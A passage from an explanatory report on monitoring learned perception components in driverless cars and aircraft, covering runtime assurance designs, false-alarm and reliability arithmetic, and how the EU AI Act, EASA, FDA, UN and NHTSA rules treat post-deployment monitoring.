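An invented example shows what the Bayesian network adds. Suppose that when the runs agree, the detector is right 99 per cent of the time in dry weather and 90 per cent of the time in heavy rain. If the car's sensors indicate a 70 per cent chance of heavy rain, the confidence is

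0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.99 ≈ 0.93.

The model's uncertainty has not changed, but the operator now has a reason to slow the car down.

The result is only as good as the probabilities, which initially come from experts. The coverage input is also questionable, because Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance measure it as the share of training samples that show a relevant situation. By this measure, 100 relevant images out of 1,000 score 0.1, while 50,000 out of a million score 0.05, although the larger set contains 500 times as many relevant examples. They demonstrate the calculation in a driving simulator with changing weather but report no figures for how often low confidence coincided with a missed object.

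Sharifi and colleagues forecast the dangerous outcome itself. For the aircraft, they define a *safety metric* as its distance from the centreline minus the permitted five metres, so the metric is negative while the aircraft is within the limit. Every second, a forecasting model takes the recent values of the metric, the neural network's outputs and conditions such as cloud cover, and predicts a range for the metric in each of the next three seconds. The team chose three seconds as the minimum time a person needs to take over.

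Suppose the aircraft is 4.2 metres from the centreline, so the metric is −0.8. The middle estimates for the next three seconds might be −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, which would not raise an alarm. A more cautious monitor uses the value that the model expects the metric to exceed only 0.5 per cent of the time. If those values for the same three seconds are −0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, the monitor raises an alarm.

The team tested four forecasting models on 1,996 simulated aircraft taxi runs and 175 short episodes in which a simulated car had to keep to its lane. For the aircraft, they also forecast whether its heading would differ from the runway's direction by five degrees or more. The table gives the results for the model that did best overall.

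| Limit | Estimate used | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's distance from centreline | Middle | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| | Cautious | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Aircraft's heading | Middle | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| | Cautious | 93.2% | 30.8% |
| Car's position in lane | Middle | 62.7% | 88.0% |
| | Cautious | 98.5% | 60.5% |

The 100 per cent figure is rounded, and the model missed about 17 violations on average. Some of its successes were probably easy, because an aircraft already following the wrong line will almost certainly still be on it three seconds later. The heading results better show the drawback of caution, since more than two-thirds of the cautious alarms were false. Accuracy generally fell when the team extended the forecast to 12 seconds.

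The forecasts also depend on the aircraft's actual distance from the centreline up to the present. A simulator supplies this exactly, and satellite navigation might supply it well enough on a real runway. Because it uses these measurements, the method can expose the steady error that consistency checks miss. For the pedestrian detector, the corresponding metric would be the distance to the nearest pedestrian, which the car does not have if it has failed to detect that person.

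### Errors that leave every signal normal

An operator can choose signals by starting from what might go wrong. For the driverless fleet, the match might look like this:

| What goes wrong | Signal most likely to reveal it | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| The image could show a pedestrian or a post | Model's confidence | The network gives both a high score |
| Cars tested only in daylight start driving at dusk | ODD membership or distance from the training data | The ODD has a light limit, or the distance reflects light |
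| Dirt covers part of the camera lens | Disagreement with the lidar | The lidar is clean and detects the object |
| The label of a tracked person keeps changing | Consistency over time | The car detects the person at all |
| A software update makes the detector slightly worse | Late labels | The labelled cases are representative |

The woman in the dark coat does not fit any of these rows. Suppose she crosses an ordinary street at midday. The network classifies her as background with a confidence of 0.99, the image resembles thousands in the training data, and the car is inside its ODD. The network misses her in every image, so its outputs are consistent. If the lidar detects her, its disagreement with the network reveals the error, but if the lidar misses her too, every signal looks the same as it would on an empty street.

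The operator can still estimate how often this happens by having people review recordings chosen at random, whether or not anything in them set off an alarm. This removes the bias towards errors that left a trace, but people have to review a lot of recordings. On the earlier figures, detecting a 10 per cent rise in missed pedestrians takes about 200,000 miles of driving, or 10,000 hours of recordings at an average of 20 miles an hour.

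## How good must a monitor be, and how is that shown?

Reviewing random recordings can show the operator how often the detector fails, but only after the cars have driven. A monitor meant to prevent a collision also has to react in time, catch enough failures, and raise few enough false alarms that people keep responding to its alarms. How fast and accurate it must be depends on the hazard and can largely be calculated. The calculations for the driverless fleet use assumed figures, not measured ones.

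### Three-quarters of a second

A car travels at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate:

15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres.

If a pedestrian first becomes visible at 30 metres, the car has 11.25 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.75 seconds. In that time, it must detect the pedestrian, decide to brake and build up pressure in the brakes.

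The deadline depends heavily on road conditions. If rain reduces braking to 4 m/s², stopping takes 28.1 metres and only 0.125 seconds remain, barely more than the interval between two images. If the car slows to 10 metres a second on the same wet road, it has 1.75 seconds. Driving more slowly can therefore gain more time than using a faster monitor.

The wait between the monitor's checks uses up part of this time. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes a monitor for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a neural network. The monitor typically runs once or ten times a second. If the car's monitor ran once a second, the car could travel 15 metres before the next check, more than the 11.25 metres available.

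### One correct alarm in a hundred

Suppose the detector fails on one image in 10,000. A monitor flags 99 per cent of these failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other images. The arithmetic for a million images is:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Detector failed | 99 | 1 |
| Detector worked | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, or about one in 100. At ten images a second, each car would raise about 360 false alarms an hour.

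Catching the last failure would add one correct alarm and hardly change this ratio. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about one image in 10,000, a hundredth of its current rate. A monitor for a rare failure therefore needs a very low false alarm rate, and a claim of "99 per cent accuracy" does little to show that it has one.

Engineers often reduce false alarms by waiting to see whether a problem persists. He et al. ignore brief errors in the network's output because the steering controller corrects them. One of their rules raises an alarm only when the aircraft's heading has been badly wrong for more than ten seconds. A car about to hit someone can't wait that long. Requiring three flagged images in a row would use 0.2 of the 0.75 seconds. It would also prevent fewer false alarms than expected, because successive images look alike, so a poster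 that triggers a false alarm in one will probably do so in the next two.

### Telling a real rise from chance

Chance variation is the difficulty for monitors that count failures across the fleet. With about 20 expected misses a day, the daily count is too noisy for the 10 per cent trigger. If misses are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, an unchanged detector would cross that trigger on about 28 per cent of days.

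Counting for longer reduces false alarms, but the operator also needs a good chance of noticing a real rise. Suppose it accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise of 10 per cent. If *N* is the expected number of misses without a rise, then approximately

0.1*N* = 1.645√*N* + 0.84√(1.1*N*),

which gives *N* ≈ 640. The fleet needs 320,000 miles, or 32 days, to reach that number. The earlier estimate of 200,000 miles was lower because it did not set a required chance of detecting the rise.

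The trigger has to be lower than the smallest rise the operator wants to detect reliably. In this calculation, it is about 6.5 per cent above the expected count. The sample requirement for the fleet set it at 10 per cent over four weeks, a period in which the cars are expected to miss about 560 pedestrians. A true rise of 10 per cent would have only an even chance of crossing that trigger in any one four-week period, while a rise of 20 per cent would cross it about 98 per cent of the time.

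All this assumes that the operator knows the original miss rate exactly. If testing recorded only 100 misses, chance alone makes that rate uncertain by about 10 per cent, which is as large as the rise the operator is trying to detect.

Showing that an event is very rare takes far more driving. If no event occurs in *n* miles, the operator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents on US roads at a little over 10 per billion miles. To show that its cars have at most 10 per billion, the operator would need to drive 300 million miles without one, which would take the fleet 82 years.

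The same problem affects the monitor, because a few thousand hours without a missed alarm can't prove that it will almost never miss one. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, without other information, *n* failure-free hours give only about an even chance of another *n*. If engineers are already 95 per cent confident from examining the design that a system has no faults, the same test lets them predict about 10*n* failure-free hours. This is a strong reason to keep a monitor simple enough for people to examine thoroughly.

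### Handing control to something simpler

*Runtime assurance* relies on this kind of monitor. The system is run by an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify, while a simple monitor checks whether the system is still safe and switches control to a fallback if it is not. The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for safely testing new controllers on safety-critical systems.

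The monitor must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent harm. *Certified Control* (2021) defines a *safe region* of states, which excludes outcomes such as collisions, and a smaller *recovery region* within it, from which the fallback can always keep the system safe. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback is full braking, which stops the car in 18.75 metres. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, the car may cover another 4.5 metres before it starts to slow. The monitor must therefore switch when the obstacle is at least 23.25 metres away.

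*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback can do much less than the advanced controller. For example, Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, responds with a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). It doesn't need to be able to complete the mission.

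Aviation has a standard for such designs, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at design time. The runway system by He and colleagues is based on this standard. A switch normally passes the neural network's position estimate to the steering controller. If the monitor detects a violation, the switch can select a simpler estimate instead, or the aircraft can stop and contact a remote operator.

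Engineers disagree about how thoroughly they must verify the fallback. One approach puts most of the verification effort into the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic. Another allows an unverified fallback if the system checks each escape plan before relying on it and keeps the latest safe plan in reserve. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that such checks can replace advance verification of the fallback. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although they occasionally gave unsafe commands.

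Checking an escape plan requires knowing what the vehicle must avoid. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a fixed area, where conventional navigation can supply its position and the boundary is known. A driverless car, by contrast, must detect pedestrians with its sensors, and if they miss someone, even a perfectly checked plan may steer the car into that person.

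### The chance that the monitor is imperfect

Engineers also need to know how much a simple monitor improves safety. The same question arose in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim credibly that it has no faults, so its target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

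As with two pedestrian detectors, multiplying the failure probabilities of the two systems would be wrong, because both are more likely to fail on the hardest demands. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoid this problem by using the probability that the simple system is *imperfect*, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand, instead of its failure probability.

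Let *p*_A be the probability that the primary system fails on a random demand and *p*_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect. The argument then takes three steps:

- If the simple system is perfect, the pair never fails.
- If it is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever the primary system does.
- Whether it is perfect is a fixed fact about its design, so for known values of *p*_A and *p*_B, a failure of the primary system on one demand does not change the probability of imperfection.

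It follows that

probability that both fail ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

If the primary system fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simple system is imperfect, the pair fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

Both systems may also depend on the same mistaken requirement or faulty part. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* for such shared causes and suggest a value of one in 100,000, which brings the total to about two in 100,000. Even if engineers improved *p*_A and *p*_B to one in 10,000 each, the total would still be about one in 100,000, because *C* would make up almost all of it. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection, so the figures only illustrate the method.

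They extend the bound to a monitor that watches a continuously operating system. The rate of undetected failures is then at most the primary system's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus the rate of failures from shared parts. If the primary system fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the product is one undetected failure in 10 million hours. But if one in 100 of the primary system's failures starts in a camera that the monitor also uses, those failures alone could go undetected once in a million hours.

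### When the monitor is learned too

The bound requires a monitor that could plausibly be perfect, a correct description of what it must detect, and a separate allowance for everything it shares with the system it monitors. A learned monitor makes all three conditions harder to meet.

Suppose a learned monitor catches 99 per cent of the detector's failures. Its developers know that it misses the rest, so it is certainly imperfect and *p*_B is 1. The bound is then just *p*_A, the failure probability without a monitor, however useful the monitor may be. Littlewood and Rushby hold that if testing reveals even one failure in the simple system, developers can no longer claim it is perfect and must replace the whole system.

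To claim a benefit, engineers would need to know how often the detector and the monitor fail together. Suppose the monitor is a second pedestrian detector. Each misses 2 per cent of pedestrians in daylight and 22 per cent at dusk, and one pedestrian in ten appears at dusk. Each therefore misses 4 per cent overall, and multiplying would predict that both miss 0.16 per cent. But even if their errors are independent within each lighting condition, the true figure is

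0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.22² = 0.0052,

or 0.52 per cent, more than three times as high.

Shared sensors and data make this worse. If both models use the same camera, dirt on the lens affects both. If both learned from images in which hardly anyone wore a dark coat, both may miss a woman wearing one, even with separate cameras and different software. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that such correlated faults are common in learned components and recommends different algorithms or types of sensor to reduce them.

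*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) tries to justify multiplying the error rates of two image classifiers that look for obstacles in front of freight trains. It tests whether the pixels that each classifier relies on are statistically independent, and infers from this that their misses are independent too. It treats bad weather separately, as a shared cause that the system can detect. The inference from pixels to misses seems doubtful, because two classifiers can rely on different parts of an image and still both miss a type of obstacle that was rare in their training data. Bloomfield and Rushby think only modest confidence in independence is feasible, though engineers can also look for signs of dependence.

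Engineers can instead measure directly how often both models miss the same pedestrian. If at least one model detects each of 3,000 representative, labelled pedestrians, the joint miss rate is below about one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. This method doesn't assume that the models' misses are independent, but it supports only modest claims.

### Hazards that the monitor adds

A monitor can also cause harm. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked their main displays for a while. The monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its designers had specified. The specification was wrong, so a proof that the software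 followed it would not have helped.

A monitor can trigger a needless fallback whenever the system is running, not only when the primary system fails. How often this is acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. Littlewood and Rushby accept a fairly modest claim for a monitor that only prompts pilots to check their fuel, but want much stronger evidence if a false alarm could be dangerous. In the fleet, false alarms that slow a car slightly can be far more frequent than ones that trigger full braking in traffic.

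According to Bloomfield and Rushby, nuclear plants reduce needless shutdowns with a limitation system, which first tries to bring the plant back within safe limits while it keeps running. A separate system shuts the plant down if that fails. A car could similarly slow down or change lanes before resorting to emergency braking. The *Synergistic Simplex* design instead lets the learned and safety components cooperate in perception. An earlier design passes information from the safe controller to the complex one to avoid unnecessary fallbacks. The two sides share each of these links, so engineers have to check that a fault cannot spread through it.

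Suppressing false alarms can also be dangerous. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could warn the crew, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have given an earlier warning and probably few false ones.

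Stale data can make a dangerous situation look safe. If a vehicle is moving towards a stationary pedestrian at 15 metres a second, a measurement that is 0.2 seconds old makes the pedestrian appear 3 metres further away than they are. If the lidar keeps sending its last image after a fault, the road can appear empty indefinitely. The monitor should therefore check the time of each measurement and treat old data as a fault, even if the values look normal.

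A monitor can also fail silently. If its software crashes, it raises no alarms, just as on a day without problems. *DPN* (2020) analyses the failure rates of a brake warning contact and includes the monitoring mechanism as a component that can fail. The monitor can send a regular signal that it is running, with a safe response if the signal stops. But a program can keep sending that signal after its detection has broken, so the operator should also test it with a known fault from time to time and check that the alarm reaches the person or system that must respond.

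Even a seemingly low alarm rate can overload people. Suppose each car raises one false alarm an hour and a remote supervisor needs two minutes to check it. With ten cars, the supervisor spends 20 minutes of every hour on false alarms, so a real alarm has about a one in three chance of arriving while they are busy. With 30 cars, false alarms take up the whole hour. The supervisor may then start to dismiss alarms without checking them properly.

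Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, an alarm that reaches a supervisor after a car has hit someone has failed, even if the monitor detected the problem correctly.

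### Testing the monitor

Engineers can test a monitor by inserting faults, replaying recordings and checking for failures that it missed in service. Each method reveals different weaknesses.

In *fault injection*, engineers cause the failures that the monitor should detect, such as a frozen lidar image, a delayed message or a dirty lens. When He and colleagues tested their runway system in a flight simulator, they chose partial obstruction of the camera by dirt or an insect. If a monitor detects all of 300 injected faults, its miss rate for faults of that kind is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The result doesn't extend to kinds of fault that nobody injected, so a team that did not design the monitor should choose at least some of the faults. The test should also continue until the car has reached a safe state, because a correct alarm is useless if the fallback doesn't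 work.

Simulation can also help set the threshold. He and colleagues varied the aircraft's starting position and heading and recorded how far it strayed from the centreline. Almost every run exceeded a limit of 30 feet, about half exceeded 40 feet, and none exceeded 50 feet. A tight limit would cause constant alarms in normal operation, while a loose one might let the aircraft leave the runway before the monitor reacted. The runs also went better when the aircraft started to the left of the centreline than to the right, which gave the developers a reason to examine the training data and the camera's position.

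*Replay* means running the monitor on recordings from real drives. It is the best way to count false alarms, because the recordings contain the shadows, posters and roadworks that engineers may not think to simulate. The recordings have to match the conditions in which the fleet will drive, since a monitor tested mostly at midday may perform much worse at dusk. Recordings contain few failures to test the monitor on. At one failure in 10,000 images, 83 hours of recordings contain about 300, many of them probably from the same few incidents, and someone has to label them. Replay also can't show what would have happened if the monitor had braked, because the recorded car drives on. Engineers need a simulator or a test track to find out whether a lorry would have hit the car from behind.

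In an *audit of missed events*, the operator looks for failures in periods without an alarm. Random sampling alone finds very few. In the earlier example, the monitor missed one failure among about 990,000 images without an alarm, so checking 10,000 of them at random would give about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. The operator should still review some recordings at random, so that it doesn't look only where it expects problems. It can also add recordings from dusk and heavy rain, and investigate every collision, near miss and complaint to see whether the monitor should have raised an alarm. Because these extra cases are not representative, the operator must correct for how it chose them before calculating a miss rate for the whole fleet.

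### Should one learned model monitor another?

The main argument for a learned monitor is that simple ones are limited. Bloomfield and Rushby report that in tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. A monitor with better perception could recognise more hazards, and early enough to slow the car gently. Even an imperfect one would help. If it resolves nine out of ten situations that would otherwise lead to emergency braking, passengers and other road users face a tenth as many sudden stops.

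The argument against using a learned monitor is that, like the model it checks, it can't be examined thoroughly enough to rule out dangerous errors, and the two may make the same ones. An attacker might also cause these errors deliberately. Bloomfield and Rushby cite research on altered images that can disrupt any image classifier. Adding a third learned model to monitor the second would not solve the problem, because the third would have the same weakness.

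Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend layers of protection, in which learned monitors handle most problems and a conventionally engineered system is the last layer. This makes sense because the safety case then relies on the learned monitors only to reduce the number of emergencies, which the operator can measure. If the learned monitors fail, the car may brake more often, but the last layer still works.

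The recommendation is hardest to follow where it matters most, such as on a busy street, where a conventional system may be unable to detect every pedestrian. Developers can then change the task instead of the monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle bus on its own closed track, where it would not need sophisticated perception. An operator that wants to stay on public streets can reduce the speed until simple sensors leave enough time to stop. An operator that does neither has to rely on learned models at every level, and should claim no more safety than it has measured for all of them together.

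## Do laws and standards say what must be monitored?

Few laws and standards for AI systems name any signals that an operator must monitor. Some prescribe a method for choosing them, while the best-known law, the EU's AI Act, mainly requires companies to have a monitoring plan.

### A plan with open contents

The AI Act places its main monitoring duties on *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, in ranking emergency calls and in many medical devices. Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A *deployer*, such as an ambulance service that uses the system, has a lighter duty to watch how it operates.

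The European Commission's official text, *Article 72*, requires providers to set up a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. They must collect and analyse relevant data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime so that they can evaluate whether it still meets the Act's technical requirements. They must also include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation.

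Article 72 doesn't specify which signals to monitor, what thresholds to apply or how often to take readings. It does still require some monitoring, because the technical requirements include accuracy, and providers must declare how accurate their system is. A provider that declares its software ranks 95 per cent of emergency calls correctly must check whether this remains true. To do so, it needs the correct ranking for at least a sample of calls, and Article 72 doesn't explain how to obtain it.

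The Act's risk management rules require providers to analyse foreseeable risks and then evaluate any further risks that the monitoring data reveal. But Article 72 does not require providers to start from the list of risks and show that a monitored signal covers each one.

The Act's original wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to adopt a template by 2 February 2026, along with a list of elements to include in every plan. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, removed that requirement so that providers would have more flexibility. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template, only three months before the first high-risk duties apply. Losing the list of elements probably matters more than losing the mandatory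 template, because the list could have required a threshold for every signal or a deadline for every response.

### What the logs must contain

High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically. The European Commission's *Article 12* defines these events by their purpose: recognising when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and supporting monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The provider has to work out which events are relevant to these purposes.

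The article is specific about only one use, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

These records help reconstruct a wrongful match but are much less useful for finding a missed one. If the system fails to recognise a wanted man whose photograph is in the database, the minimum log shows when the system ran and what it searched, but not the image in which it missed him. Privacy is a good reason not to keep every face that passes a camera, but the only list of signals in the Act's logging rules still has the same blind spot as the pedestrian detector. The provider may not be able to fill the gap either, because Article 72 does not cover the sensitive operational data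 of police forces that use the system.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes the broader objection that current logs do not satisfy Article 12. These logs typically record inputs, outputs, times, software versions and errors, whereas many serious failures arise in how people and the system share the work. For example, a dispatcher may accept a low ranking for an emergency call because she believes a colleague has already checked it. The log would show an apparently normal call, ranking and acceptance. The Article's wording gives the paper's reading some support, since a breakdown in supervision can create a risk, but a provider could just as easily take "events" to mean technical events.

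### Deadlines that start with awareness

The Act is far more precise once harm has occurred. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets deadlines for reporting a *serious incident*, an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to harm such as a death. The provider must notify the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

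The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before it alters the system in any way that could obscure the cause. The authorities have seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 (*AI Act*, 2025). According to the law firm Freshfields, under these rules the provider's duties pass to a deployer who cannot reach the provider, for instance because the provider has not answered within 24 hours. The guidance was due by August 2025, but a year later *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed it as a draft.

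Near misses fall outside the definition, so a provider need not report an emergency call that its software ranked too low if the ambulance still arrived in time. The deadlines also depend on when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider whose monitoring is too weak to connect a death with a wrong ranking may never have to report it.

### Who is covered, and from when

Sources disagree even on when the duties start. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, lists the duties to monitor and to report incidents as in force since 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka says incident reporting starts later, on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

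The confusion comes from the Omnibus, which postponed the part of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk and sets requirements for them. Articles 72 and 73 are in another part, which kept its original date, so formally they already apply. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. The later dates are therefore probably more accurate in practice.

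Many systems will be exempt even then. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without additional obligations as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption is odd for monitoring purposes, because a system can become unsafe without any change to its design.

Article 72 would largely not apply to the driverless fleet for a different reason, which is that the AI Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own sectoral laws. According to the European Parliament and Council, those laws will in time include requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which cover logging but not the monitoring plan. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, but the Commission must also carry the substance of Articles 72 and 73 over into the machinery rules by August 2028. Factory robots will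 therefore come under a monitoring duty modelled on the AI Act, while the duty for driverless cars will depend on vehicle law.

### Thresholds chosen in advance

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has come closest to prescribing a method. Its concept paper on machine learning sets objectives for companies seeking approval for an AI system. They should identify the data they need to record for a continuing safety assessment, and define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that the design assumptions still hold.

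EASA leaves the choice of signals to the applicant. For example, for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, the applicant might propose the distance from the centreline as the metric, an average below 10 feet as the target, 40 feet as the threshold and every 100 taxi runs as the evaluation period. These figures are invented. An inspector could challenge each figure in such a plan before the aircraft entered service, but would have nothing specific to challenge if the plan only promised to "monitor steering performance".

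The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is still turning it into rules. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, describe this work as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA put the first proposal out for three months of public consultation and planned a second for 2026 to apply it to each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

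Under the first proposal, applicants must assess risks, including those specific to AI, before they seek authorisation, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA also intends, at first, to keep safety-related systems from learning while in service. This should make monitoring easier, because a shift in the readings must then come from the surroundings, the hardware, an approved update or chance.

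The approach still depends on what the applicant knows about operating conditions. Christensen and colleagues point out that experts often describe the operational design domain (ODD) incompletely, although certification relies on it. Experts can usually give a range for each condition, but find it much harder to specify how conditions interact, such as how visibility and weather together affect the right landing speed. An applicant could set sensible thresholds for wind and visibility separately and have no alarm for a dangerous combination of the two.

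### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles changes to AI devices mainly by having manufacturers describe them beforehand. Its guidance on *predetermined change control plans*, finalised in December 2024, explains how a manufacturer can get future modifications approved together with the device. The plan describes the modifications, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer that wants to retrain a model that detects strokes on brain scans has to state in advance what performance the new version must reach.

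This method includes thresholds, but it covers only changes the manufacturer intends to make. A hospital that buys a new scanner can change the model's inputs without anyone modifying the device. Filing such a plan is also optional.

In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. It asked which metrics to use, where to find data after release, what should trigger a response, and how users' behaviour affects results. The agency said it was not proposing new expectations. The questions include most of what a monitoring requirement has to specify, and the FDA asked them after it had already authorised many hundreds of AI devices.

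General device law requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions within 30 days, or within five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm. European device law has its own reporting rules, so for AI in medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act only adds a requirement to report breaches of fundamental rights.

### Rules for the driverless fleet

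The UN regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, applies much more directly to the fleet. It requires continuous monitoring, data storage, a safety case and a safety management system, which is the manufacturer's procedures for managing risk throughout the vehicle's life. The manufacturer must also report to the authorities on safety in service. An inspector can therefore compare the monitoring with the safety case, although the manufacturer produces both.

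The US road safety agency, NHTSA, set a simpler rule in its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The manufacturers and operators named in the order must report certain crashes if the automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the version in force since June 2025, they must report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or involve a pedestrian, within five days and less serious ones monthly.

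Companies have little room for interpretation because a crash is fairly easy to recognise. But the order doesn't require anyone to look for cases where a vehicle failed to detect a pedestrian who was not harmed. The reports also don't show how far each fleet drove, so they can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

Two standards for road vehicles start from the hazard instead. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector working as designed but failing to recognise a person in unusual clothing. Developers look for weaknesses and circumstances that could cause dangerous behaviour, and keep looking for new ones after release. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies a similar approach to AI components, including their training data, the argument for their safety, and their operation in service. Both standards help developers find signals to monitor, but neither sets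 a limit on missed pedestrians. They are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them.

### The texts compared

| Text | Who must monitor | What it specifies | Link to hazard analysis | What must be reported, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider, with a lighter duty on the deployer | A plan; log contents for remote biometric identification only | Monitoring data must feed the risk analysis, but signals need not come from it | Serious incidents within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement |
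| EASA concept paper | Company seeking approval | A method: data, metrics, targets, thresholds and evaluation periods | Yes, through the safety assessment | Left to general aviation rules |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Manufacturer that files a plan | A method for testing planned modifications | Yes, for the risks of each modification | Under general device law, deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions within 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent |
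| UN regulation on automated driving | Manufacturer | Continuous monitoring and data storage | Yes, through the safety case | Safety in service, to the authorities |
| NHTSA crash order | No duty to monitor; named companies must report | Crashes | No | Most serious crashes within 5 days, others monthly |
| ISO 21448 | Developer that adopts it | A method for finding hazardous weaknesses and circumstances | Yes | Nothing to a regulator |
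| ISO/PAS 8800 | Developer that adopts it | A similar method for AI components | Yes | Nothing to a regulator |

The concrete events that these texts require every company to report are nearly always harms that have already happened. The texts leave each company to choose the earlier warning signs. UL 4600 likewise leaves the developer to choose the safety performance indicators.

### Should the law name the signals?

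The main argument against naming specific figures to monitor is that uses differ too much. The AI Act covers software that ranks job applicants and software that ranks emergency calls, and the number of cardiac arrests ranked too low is vital only for the emergency software. Any list general enough for both would contain little beyond accuracy, errors and complaints, which most companies already track. A detailed list would also become outdated quickly, and companies might improve the listed figures at the expense of everything else.

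Legislators would also struggle to find signals worth naming in law. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, draws on the NIST report by Rao and colleagues to argue that the AI Act demands monitoring for which no validated methods or agreed metrics exist. The same gap appears in ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, which requires documented monitoring processes. Gauci expects the missing detail to come from technical standards and clearer guidance, but the EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late, so providers may wait some time for it.

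The opposing argument is that a plan can be formally complete and still cover the wrong measurements. Suppose the provider of the emergency-call software tracks uptime, response times, complaints and the overall share of calls ranked correctly. It names a responsible manager, reviews the figures every month and files the plan with the technical documentation. The software handles 10,000 calls a month, including 50 about cardiac arrests. It ranks two of those 50 too low before an update and four after it. The overall share of correct rankings falls by 0.02 percentage points, and the other figures do not change.

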